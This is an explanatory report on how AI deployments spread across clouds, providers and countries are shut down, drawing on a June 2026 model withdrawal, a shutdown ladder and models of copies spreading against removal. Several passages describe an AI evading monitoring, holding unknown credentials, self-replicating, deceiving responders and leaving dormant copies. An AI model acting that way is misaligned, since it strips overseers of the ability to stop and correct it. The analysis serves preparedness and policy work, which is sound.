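# Shutting down AI systems that run across many clouds and countries

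## What has to be stopped, and where it can be stopped

Shutting down an AI system means ending the computation that produces its behaviour, or at least cutting that computation off from the world. This is easy for a program on one computer. But a leading commercial AI model runs on many machines at once, in several companies' data centres across more than one country, and each company holds only some of the controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there is "no single plug to pull". Researchers, policymakers and some AI companies have warned that a model might one day act against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and those people would then need to stop all of it.

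Up to three organisations are responsible. The developer trained the model, the operator runs the deployment (the running model and everything that keeps it running), and the provider rents out the computers. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

### The parts of a deployment

A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. To run the model, a server loads the weights into the memory of its chips and begins answering requests. Each running instance is a copy. Stopping a copy doesn't affect the file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can start another. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run a given model are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the sites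 that could have trained it.

Operators who run hundreds of copies use an orchestrator, which is software that keeps a set number of copies running and replaces any that stop. The documentation page *ReplicaSet* describes how this works in Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator. An engineer sets the desired number of copies, and the software creates or deletes copies until the actual number matches. It replaces a copy lost to a machine failure, and it also replaces one that a worried engineer deletes. Deleting copies one by one therefore has no lasting effect unless somebody also lowers the desired number to zero. Deleting the object that controls the copies normally deletes them too, but one option removes only that object and leaves the copies running with nothing managing them. Even after copies are told to terminate, they may take a long time to stop.

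The orchestrator in turn depends on the cloud beneath it, which has two layers. *Control planes and data planes*, published by Amazon's cloud business AWS, defines the control plane as the layer that creates, changes, lists and deletes resources. The data plane does the actual work, such as running virtual machines and reading and writing stored files. AWS deliberately keeps data planes simpler so that they fail less often. It also designs them to keep working without the control plane, a property it calls static stability. According to AWS's *Static stability*, a virtual machine that has launched can keep running, and even restart after a reboot, without the control plane. This design suits a shop or a bank, but it complicates an emergency stop, because the command to delete a machine goes through the control plane, which is more likely to fail, and the machine keeps running if it does.

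Customers reach the copies through accounts and prove who they are with credentials, which are keys, passwords or tokens that let a program act on a system. Many customers now run agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by taking their own actions, and an agent needs credentials for each system it acts on. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, a guide to one way of buying the company's Claude models, lists credential vaults, stored memory and scheduled runs among the features of its agent service. Microsoft offers Claude with connectors to remote servers and a tool that fetches web pages. An agent can therefore leave traces and start further work on systems that neither the developer nor the provider owns.

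### Why one model runs in several places

Claude is a well-documented example. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specification page for a model released on 1 September 2026, lists five platforms: Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS. Two of these involve Amazon, but different companies operate them, which matters a good deal for a shutdown. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, with Amazon handling log-in and billing, while AWS operates Bedrock. AWS's documentation makes the same distinction and describes Bedrock as running entirely on infrastructure that AWS controls.

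According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS places each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter. This protects customers' data, but it also implies that Anthropic would have to ask AWS to shut down the Bedrock copies of Claude, because it could not log in and do so itself.

Anthropic also tells customers that Claude Platform on AWS uses separate capacity from both Bedrock and Anthropic's own service, and that they can switch between them when one fails. Buying through AWS doesn't guarantee that the model runs there, because Anthropic may run it outside AWS for customer workspaces created before 18 September 2026. Microsoft offers Claude in one region in the eastern United States and one in Sweden, according to its documentation from the summer of 2026.

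OpenAI's models have spread in a similar way. GPT-6 Astra became available through Amazon Bedrock in September (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). A month earlier, AWS had introduced automatic routing for the older GPT-5.6 models, which sends each request to whichever of several regions has capacity (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026).

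Scarce computing capacity explains much of this. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how Anthropic scrambled for capacity from SpaceX, Google and others after demand surprised the company. Anthropic also trains and runs Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, because it says the variety lets it match each job to suitable hardware and makes the service more resilient (Anthropic 2026). Customers are another reason. According to Amazon (2026), large firms want the best models inside the cloud they already trust.

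A developer that sets up its own data centres would not necessarily control the buildings. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. But Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that the investors Macquarie and GIC will own and fund new American sites, with Anthropic as the tenant.

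### Halting, isolating and withdrawing access

People use "shut it down" for at least three different actions, and each of them leaves something behind.

Halting a deployment means ending the computation of every running copy. The weights remain on disk, so the operator, or anyone else who can access the file, can start the model again. *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article by the financial technology trade publication A-Team Insight, notes that queued tasks may keep running after the model has stopped, and that an agent may already have launched jobs, changed records or passed instructions to other services. The agent's credentials stay valid until someone revokes them. If the halt covers only one site, failover systems may move the service's traffic to another region.

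Isolating a deployment means leaving the copies running but cutting off their network access, credentials and tools, which preserves evidence. Kubernetes' documentation suggests detaching a copy from its controller for a similar purpose, to debug it or recover data. According to the same documentation, the orchestrator will start a replacement unless someone also changes the desired number of copies. Isolation also depends on how complete the list of connections is, because a copy with one forgotten token is still connected.

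Withdrawing customer access is the mildest of the three. The provider or developer disables an account or a key, which stops that customer's requests while every copy of the model keeps running for everyone else. This suits problems confined to one customer or one agent, and vendors already sell finer-grained versions of it. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. Withdrawing one customer's access is not enough when the fault is in the model, since any other customer's session could show the same fault. It may not even stop a single customer who has accounts on two platforms. For example, Anthropic keeps a customer's organisation on Claude Platform on AWS separate from any the customer already has with Anthropic directly, and both can carry traffic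 at the same time.

### Whose copies they are

How hard it is to stop a copy depends more on who controls the machine it runs on than on the technology. Copies that the operator runs itself or contracts for are the easiest to reach. For Anthropic, these include Claude on Bedrock. AWS holds the controls, but it is a known company that Anthropic has a contract with and can call.

Licensed and downloaded copies are harder to stop. Some developers license their weights to other firms for private use, and some publish them for anyone to download. The developer may then have legal rights over what the holder does, but it cannot turn the model off. In Colgan and colleagues' main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased space in a shared data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer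 no operational control over the adapted agent or its hardware. When the agent begins breaking into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, the developer cannot shut it down, and the firm, which could, sees nothing wrong in its own logs. Downloaded weights are harder still, because the developer may not know who holds them.

Unauthorised copies run without the permission of whoever owns the weights or the machine. A thief might start them, or in principle the model itself might. Although this is the case that worries many people most, the white paper excludes it in a footnote. According to the footnote, some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, and cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself faster than people can find it and issue an order.

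The closest precedent for dealing with unauthorised copies is the long effort against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal, usually without their owners' knowledge. For years, police forces and technology companies have fought them through takedowns, which are coordinated actions to disable the servers, internet domains or infected machines. The comparison is imperfect because a botnet program can run on a home computer, while a frontier model needs far more memory and processing power, which should leave fewer places to hide a copy.

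### A ladder of stopping points

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible interventions in six levels, from the most precise and least disruptive to the bluntest. They wrote the ranking for the United States.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Detect the misbehaviour | Developer, operator | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
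| 2. Credentials | Revoke credentials or disconnect from the network voluntarily | Developer, provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Model | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4. Facility | Shut down the data centre | Company running the data centre | The company is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
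| 5. Network | Compel others to disconnect the site | Network carriers, internet exchanges, shared data centres | Many private parties have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6. Grid | Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The first two rungs have already shown some weakness. The white paper cites signs that agents under test may be able to get around monitoring, and reports that agents have acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. The paper is mainly about the last rung, and it finds that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough.

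The Claude example makes the third rung seem too simple. The table lists only the developer as acting there, but AWS operates the model on Bedrock, so a model-level shutdown needs both the developer and AWS to act. Monitoring is also split between companies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for breaches of AWS's or the developer's rules, with what customers send and receive stored or reviewed only in limited circumstances. A developer looking for a pattern across all copies of its model would therefore see only part of their activity.

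Damage to bystanders also begins at the fourth rung. A-Team Insight notes that a data centre hosting one dangerous workload may also host trading systems, settlement and compliance archives for firms with no part in the incident. The company running the site therefore has a legitimate reason to hesitate.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the upper rungs might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the credentials and monitoring against their owners, or nobody can agree quickly enough that control is lost. A capable system could bring about all four, for instance by deceiving the people who would give the order, and the rungs would then fail together. Treating the six rungs as independent would therefore understate the chance that all of them fail, making it look small even if each failed half the time. An ordinary software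 fault does not resist being shut down, so in that case the rungs should be much closer to independent.

### A deployment of 400 copies

In a hypothetical deployment, 400 copies of a model are running. The company that developed the model runs 240 of them on provider A and 120 on provider B, under its own accounts, with a separate orchestrator on each provider. A licensee runs the other 40 on provider C, in another country, from its own stored copy of the weights.

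Stopping everything on A leaves 160 copies, or 40% of the total. Stopping everything on B as well leaves 40, and the company has no command that can stop them. It can only ask the licensee to stop them, or ask someone to compel the licensee.

The most important measure is the stop time, which runs from the first warning sign to the end of the last copy's activity. It equals the slowest of the three stops. Suppose the copies on A stop 10 minutes after the warning, those on B after an hour, and those on C after three days of telephone calls and lawyers' letters. Ninety per cent of the copies have stopped within the hour, but the stop time is still three days. Between the warning and the stop, the copies on A run for 240 × 1/6 = 40 copy-hours, those on B for 120 × 1 = 120, and those on C for 40 × 72 = 2,880. C therefore accounts for about 95% of the running time after the warning, though it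 has only a tenth of the copies.

These figures hold only if the company knows about all 400 copies and no orchestrator restarts any of them. They also leave out unauthorised copies, which would not appear in the company's records.

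## The view that operators can stop what they run

According to the most reassuring view of AI shutdown, the company running a leading model can stop it. The model needs many expensive chips, which sit in data centres with known owners, and the company holds the accounts and keys that start and stop each copy. If the company fails to act, its provider can cut off its service. A misbehaving deployment would then be a serious incident, but engineers could end it within hours.

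The best evidence for this view dates from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its two most powerful models and the company withdrew them from every customer the same evening.

### Few places to run

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says in an appendix on emergencies that shutting down AI systems confined to data centres is "relatively technically straightforward". The three researchers base their argument on computing hardware, which they choose as the main place for governments to intervene to halt dangerous AI worldwide. Only a few dozen factories make the advanced chips, suppliers can track where the chips go, and inspectors can count them in data centres. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that loss of control over AI could end in human extinction, so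 they have no obvious motive to make shutdown look easy.

They also give preliminary estimates of how ready each measure is. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, and "low" means that not even a working prototype exists. Data-centre controls, including kill switches for chips, are graded high, as are tracking chip shipments and inspecting sites. Chips that report their own location and restrictions on consumer hardware are graded low. The grades cover only technology, so a high grade doesn't mean that anyone has installed the controls.

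The same appendix makes an exception for systems that have left the data centre. Barnett and his co-authors think an AI spread widely across personal computers would be much harder to shut down, and they are unsure whether anyone could do it. Responders would first have to find the machines, which would be easy in the optimistic scenario, where the copies occupy a few data centres, but may be "effectively impossible" if they run on home computers or a botnet. The claim that operators can shut a system down therefore depends on keeping the weights inside the data centre, and the paper grades the security of weights as only medium, meaning that it still needs significant work.

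For now, Claude's hardware fits the optimistic scenario. Microsoft (2026) says the Claude models on its Azure cloud run on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra systems, connected by InfiniBand, a fast network that lets many chips work together. Few organisations own similar hardware. This could change, since Barnett and his colleagues warn that better algorithms may reduce the computing power that dangerous uses require until consumer machines matter too.

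### Accounts, keys and practice

The operator of a hosted service can refuse any request that names a particular model, cutting off millions of people without touching their computers. Providers also get regular practice at removing models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record that Google discontinued two older Gemini models on 1 June, including for customers who had reserved capacity. An emergency shutdown is harder than a planned retirement, but it probably uses many of the same tools.

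An operator can also cut off a single customer. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had already revoked one global telecom company's access to Mythos. The White House had complained that the model had reached an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

Anthropic could see more of what customers did with Fable 5 than with its other models. It required prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. GitHub (2026), whose coding assistant Copilot offered Fable 5, told customers that prompts and answers from the other Claude models in Copilot would still not be retained. The retention rule partly addresses the concern that a developer selling through other companies can't see what its model is doing, but somebody still has to look at the records in time.

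### From release to the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. AWS (2026) listed Fable 5 on Bedrock in Virginia and Stockholm, and on Claude Platform on AWS in North America, South America, Europe and Asia Pacific. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also offered Fable 5 at launch.

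Two days later Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its providers, told US officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Sources on the two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) much the same, adding that the company had not previously been told of such a threat. But an official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Digital Today, citing Politico, reported that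 the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours and that Anthropic refused. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue.

These accounts come mostly from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, and they may partly describe different calls. But both sides agree that officials asked for a withdrawal before ordering anything. A 90-minute deadline starting at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30 p.m., and Fable 5 was still answering customers more than seven hours after that.

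According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a written export control directive at 5:21 p.m. that barred all foreign nationals from both models. The government has not published the directive. Anthropic complied, though it disputed the reasoning. It said that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws.

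### How long each channel took

Several companies posted notices that night, and monitoring sites kept timestamped copies. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice, and its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces AWS's. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026) give the times for two companies that build Claude into their products. The most precise record comes from Willison (2026), a customer and programmer who writes about AI. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped answering.

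| Channel | Recorded event | Eastern time | Time after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's status page | Anthropic announces the suspension | 8:50 p.m. | 3 h 29 min |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS reports that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | 9:26 p.m. | 4 h 5 min |
| Anthropic's own service | Willison's script gets its first refusal | 9:59 p.m. | 4 h 38 min |
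| Notion | Notion reports that it has disabled Fable 5 | 11:04 p.m. | 5 h 43 min |
| Netlify | Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | 4:25 a.m., 13 June | 11 h 4 min |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub suspends access | 12 June, hour not given | Unknown |
| Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | No timed notice of the withdrawal | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the time for Anthropic's own service comes from a direct test of the model. The other times come from announcements, which can be made before or after access ends. Anthropic's status page announced the suspension 69 minutes before Willison lost access, so an official relying on that page would have believed the model was off while it was still answering. AWS's notice gives the time by which Anthropic had asked for the removal, but not when AWS finished it. Google Cloud's release notes have an entry for Fable 5's release but none for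 its removal. Anthropic later promised to re-enable the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which implies that all three had removed it but doesn't show how quickly.

The switch itself was fast. Willison's script got a normal answer just before 9:58 p.m. and a refusal at 9:59. His test covered only one account on one channel, but Axios also reports that users had lost access by about 10 p.m. It is unclear how much of the preceding four and a half hours was spent on engineering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues were still arguing with officials after learning that the controls were coming, so a company that wanted to stop its model might have been quicker.

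The stop time depends heavily on which event counts as the first warning. On Anthropic's own service, the stop took 4 hours 38 minutes from the written order, about nine hours from the 1 p.m. call, and roughly a day from Amazon's warning to the government. By each measure, people spent far longer deciding than the service took to start refusing Willison's requests.

Products built on Fable 5 also needed changes. *Duo* (2026), an incident record from the software company GitLab, describes sustained errors in its chat assistant until engineers removed Fable 5 from the company's services. Notion kept its custom agents running by moving those that used Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order didn't cover. This is sensible if the fault lies in the model. But if an agent had already stored bad instructions or started harmful jobs, the replacement model might follow those instructions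 or continue those jobs.

Anthropic withdrew access to the models, but nothing it published shows when, or whether, it shut down the copies. Withdrawing access has much the same effect, because a language model computes in response to requests, and a copy that receives none sits idle. A long-running agent would also be refused, because it has to call the model again for each new step. But the withdrawal applied to customers, and the order left Anthropic free to let its American employees keep using both models.

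### Why everyone lost access

The directive was about foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic said this was because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. An internet address gives a rough location and a payment card gives a billing country, but neither shows citizenship, so a French engineer working in Boston would look the same as an American one. Many people also reached Fable 5 through another company's product, so Anthropic may not have known who they were.

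Anthropic could therefore cut off one customer or shut down a whole model, but it had no way to block a category of people. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would mean collecting more personal information from everyone, and a company can't build them at short notice.

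An operator may also want to stop only the copies of a misbehaving model that have a certain tool, or only the agents that read a certain poisoned document. If it can't identify those from its records, it has to stop either everything, which is expensive, or nothing. Anthropic complained that the order had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people. A shutdown that large gives an operator a reason to wait for more evidence while the problem continues. Anthropic could still separate one model from another, however, so Opus 4.8 and the rest of the Claude range stayed available.

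### Coming back

The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that government intervention had never before led to the suspension of general access to a model.

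Anthropic had said the clouds would follow as quickly as possible, and Bedrock did so soon after. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, describes a successful request at 3:50 p.m. Japan time on 1 July (2:50 a.m. in Washington). Two other ways of reaching the model on Bedrock still returned errors. This suggests that responders should test each route into a model separately, even within one cloud, because a partial stop would be more serious than a partial restart, which only inconveniences customers.

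Classmethod also found that the list of regions had changed. On 10 June its engineers saw Fable 5 in two Bedrock regions, Virginia and Stockholm. On 1 July they found it in Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo, but no longer in Stockholm. An emergency plan that named the two original regions would have been out of date within three weeks.

### What made this case easy

Fable 5 didn't resist, and nobody suggested that it was trying to keep itself running. The government's complaint was about what people could get the model to do. Anthropic's controls worked, its staff could trust the information from their own systems, and there were no known copies outside the company and its providers. The order also named the models, so nobody had to work out which ones to stop.

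In *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal and practical ways to halt AI systems, Perez (2026) argues that AI agents lack several of these advantages. Many parties share control of an agent, stopping it in one place may leave it active elsewhere, and a capable system may work around attempts to stop it. The following month, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had to stop an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from.

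Perez also used two language models from different laboratories to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. This figure helps put one well-documented success in context, but it isn't a failure rate for emergency stops, because it includes cases in which nobody tried. Incidents that someone stopped early may also be less likely to be recorded. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, Perez found that informational, economic and societal harms mostly continued for lack of legal authority or an institution able to act. Incidents involving agents mostly continued for lack of technical means. Anthropic had the technical means in June, so its experience may be a poor guide to incidents involving agents.

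A single successful test is also consistent with a wide range of failure rates. A shutdown procedure that fails 30% of the time would still probably pass one test.

The June withdrawal is fairly strong evidence that operators can stop copies they run themselves or have placed with a provider under contract, because it extended to Bedrock, where AWS had to act on Anthropic's request. It is not evidence about licensed, downloaded or unauthorised copies. The only argument that operators can stop unauthorised copies is the one from hardware, which holds as long as such copies need a data centre and somebody can find out which one.

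## The view that a widely spread system could outlast the effort to stop it

Shutting down 99% of copies would be a good result for most software. People who worry about losing control of AI think it could still be a failure for an AI system, because one remaining copy with suitable hardware might start others. They doubt responders could find every copy of a system that had spread across many machines and countries, and they expect the system to have a head start.

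Much of the case for this view comes from researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. They warn that containment may not work if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. They also found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response, so an organisation could see the warning signs and still spend hours debating whether they amounted to an emergency.

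The RAND warning applies to systems that are detected late. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, likewise describes a limited time in which to respond. A capable system that has just begun to operate independently still depends on computers that responders can identify. Once it has set up redundant copies elsewhere, responders may no longer know which computers it depends on. Gruetzemacher also expects the scale of the necessary response to jump once an incident spreads beyond one data centre. Responders would probably need to restrict a great many data centres, since a system able to spread to two or three could usually spread further.

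Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that distribution alone doesn't put a system beyond control. They argue that an off switch works when people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. Many commercial deployments meet these conditions. The dispute is about systems that have spread to places where nobody responsible holds the controls.

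### How much hardware a copy needs

Colgan and colleagues point out that far more sites can run a model than could have trained it, because running it takes much less computing. By a common rule of thumb, training uses about three times as many calculations per fragment of text as running does. If a model was trained on 20 trillion fragments, one copy producing 100 fragments a second would need about 19,000 years to use as much computing as the training did.

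Memory is a tighter limit, because a running copy has to hold its weights in memory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would fill about 5,000 gigabytes, so models of this size have to run in data centres. A model with 5 billion parameters would need about 5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

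The hardware reply is therefore strong for the largest models but weak for small ones that anyone can download. Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic found in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that, in simplified tests, the downloadable model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. Models small enough for household devices completed many of the steps but not the whole sequence.

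Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, said on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and left out ordinary security on the target machines. These are good reasons not to read the results as a forecast of an outbreak. The tests measured what models could do when instructed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously.

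But the hardware limit is also easing, as Barnett and his colleagues warned it might. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even if they do, they might not succeed against defended machines. Still, a shutdown plan that relies on capable models being too big to hide would need regular revision.

A copy in a data centre also needs somebody's account. Renting computers creates a customer record and a running bill, and the provider can close the account. In tests published in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that models could start machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass the providers' identity checks. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

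The billing trail is more useful against a large operation than a small one, because a bill for thousands of servers should prompt questions, while a bill for one looks ordinary. The trail is least useful when a copy runs on a hijacked machine or an honest customer's account, because the bill then goes to the victim, who may not read it for weeks.

### The chance of stopping every copy

The earlier hypothetical deployment has 400 copies, with 240 on provider A, 120 on B and 40 on C. If a stop command works on each copy independently with probability p, the chance that all of them stop is p⁴⁰⁰.

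If a shutdown command has an independent 99% chance of stopping each of 400 copies, it stops all of them only about 2% of the time, and four survive on average. If the chance is 99.99%, it stops them all about 96% of the time. An operator that wanted a 95% chance of stopping every copy would need a command that failed on no more than one copy in about 7,800.

Responders can also try again. If a second command has an independent 99% chance of stopping each surviving copy, the chance that a given copy survives both rounds is one in 10,000, and the chance of stopping every copy rises from 2% to 96%. This works only if responders can see which copies survived and nothing starts new ones between the rounds.

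In most commercial deployments, copies of an AI system do not fail independently. Copies on the same provider usually share a control plane and a log-in system, and often an orchestrator. If the control plane goes down, a command that depends on it fails for every copy on that provider. A mistake in the orchestrator's settings could restart every copy it manages.

Suppose instead that each provider has a 99% chance of stopping all its copies and otherwise stops none. Each copy still has a 99% chance of being stopped, and the average number of survivors is still four. But the chance that all three providers succeed, leaving no survivors, is 0.99³, or about 97%. Failures are rarer, but when one happens, about 135 copies survive on average, compared with about four in the independent case.

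Repeating the command also helps less against a shared fault, because the second attempt may fail at the same broken log-in. The providers may also share a fault. If all three commands go through one company system that has a 5% chance of being unavailable, the chance of complete success falls from 97% to about 92%, and no improvement at the providers could raise it above 95%. As with the rungs of the ladder, safeguards that look separate can fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki attribute this to shared communications, institutions or information.

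The 2% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a company's own deployment. The calculation assumes that each copy is stopped independently, which fits better when copies run on unrelated machines with different owners, but a 99% chance of stopping each one then looks far too optimistic. If responders had a 90% chance of stopping each of 400 such copies, their chance of stopping all of them in one round would be practically zero.

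### Spread against removal

So far the number of copies has been fixed. If copies can start others, responders have to remove them faster than they spread.

Suppose that there are 1,000 copies. Each starts new ones at an average rate of r per hour, and responders remove each at a rate of k per hour. After t hours, the expected number of copies is

N(t) = 1,000 × e^((r − k)t)

where e is about 2.718. With r = 0.1 and k = 0.2, the number falls by roughly a tenth every hour, and it takes ln(1,000) ÷ 0.1, or about 69 hours, before fewer than one copy is expected. Responders have to remove about 2,000 copies in that time, because the original 1,000 start nearly 1,000 more.

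| Spread rate r, per hour | Removal rate k, per hour | What happens to 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Fewer than one expected after 35 hours |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Fewer than one expected after 69 hours |
| 0.19 | 0.2 | Fewer than one expected after 691 hours, or 29 days |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | The expected number stays at 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | The expected number doubles every 14 hours |

The outcome depends on the difference between the two rates. When they are nearly equal, a small change in either one can determine whether the shutdown succeeds quickly, takes a month, or fails while the system keeps growing.

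A copy can also remain after the expected number falls below one. If each copy spreads and disappears at random at these rates, there is a 39% chance that at least one remains after 69 hours. Responders would need about 108 hours to be 99% sure of having removed them all.

The real rates could differ greatly from these. Zhou and Freeman think a system spreading across cheap household devices would have no central point to shut off, but might take days to double. Doubling every three days corresponds to an r of about 0.01 per hour, so responders would need to remove about a fifth of the copies every day to keep the number from growing. An operator could easily do that in its own data centre, but it would be much harder in private homes, where the owners might not know anything was wrong.

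The model also assumes that responders remove the same share of the copies however many there are. A team with limited staff is more likely to have a maximum number it can remove per hour. Suppose the team can remove 150 copies an hour, while each copy starts new ones at a rate of 0.1 per hour. A thousand copies then produce about 100 new ones an hour, and the team clears them all in 11 hours. At 1,500 copies, the team can only keep the number steady, and above that the number grows. If nobody acts, 1,000 copies become 1,500 in about four hours. This is one way that Somani and colleagues could be right about late detection, since the same team would succeed or fail depending on when it started.

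Neither the rate of removal nor the rate of spread is likely to stay constant. Removal probably slows towards the end, because responders find the easiest copies first. Spread should slow too, as suitable machines run out and their owners secure them. The slowdown in spread could stop the system's growth even without responders, though possibly only after it had reached a very large number of machines.

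### Containing a system and eradicating it

Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control into two steps. The first, containment, cuts off things the system depends on, such as data centres, networks and power, so that it can no longer operate and spread freely. Copies may survive this step. The second, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation, is to eliminate the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions.

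The order matters because lifting the restrictions too early can let the system grow back to its earlier size. In the spread model, suppose a large effort has reduced the system to one copy, and officials then lift the restrictions. Removal falls to 0.05 per hour while spread stays at 0.1. The last copy and its descendants have an even chance of dying out. Otherwise they multiply, and the expected number passes 1,000 again after 138 hours, or just under six days. Some botnets have returned in a similar way after takedowns.

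The difficulty of the second step depends on what went wrong. If several automated systems triggered each other by accident, disabling the mechanism that links them may be enough. A system working against its operators is harder to remove, because it might deceive the people trying to remove it or leave inactive copies that start again later. Gruetzemacher thinks the only reliable solution is to keep the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but that nobody would choose this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. Even containment may not be possible on a global scale, since a RAND paper on global technical options, which Gruetzemacher cites, describes completely shutting down the world's networks as particularly difficult.

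This distinction also supports the optimists' best reply, which is that a surviving copy is dangerous only if it can do something harmful. For that it needs computing power, access to other systems and often money, and using these makes it easier to find. Gruetzemacher uses the term "nuisance rogue" for the weaker case, a system that resists control and could do significant harm but lacks the ability or access to be hard to contain. Sytsma (2026) makes a related argument about the spread of dangerous AI capabilities in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concluding that in the long run control depends less on the models than on what turns them into harms.

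The reply is weaker against large numbers of copies. Gruetzemacher also describes a swarm of modestly capable copies that people would struggle to eradicate because there are so many and they adapt. Better small models would make each copy more dangerous without making it easier to find. A copy that stays quiet to avoid detection is harmless during that time, but it can do harm once it becomes active.

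The two sides are partly using different standards of success. Removing every copy of a widely distributed system is very hard, and practically impossible if the model's weights are public. Whether the remaining copies can be kept from doing serious harm depends on how much hardware a harmful copy needs. For now the largest models still need data centres, so the argument that distribution defeats shutdown is much stronger if success means removing every copy than if it means preventing serious harm.

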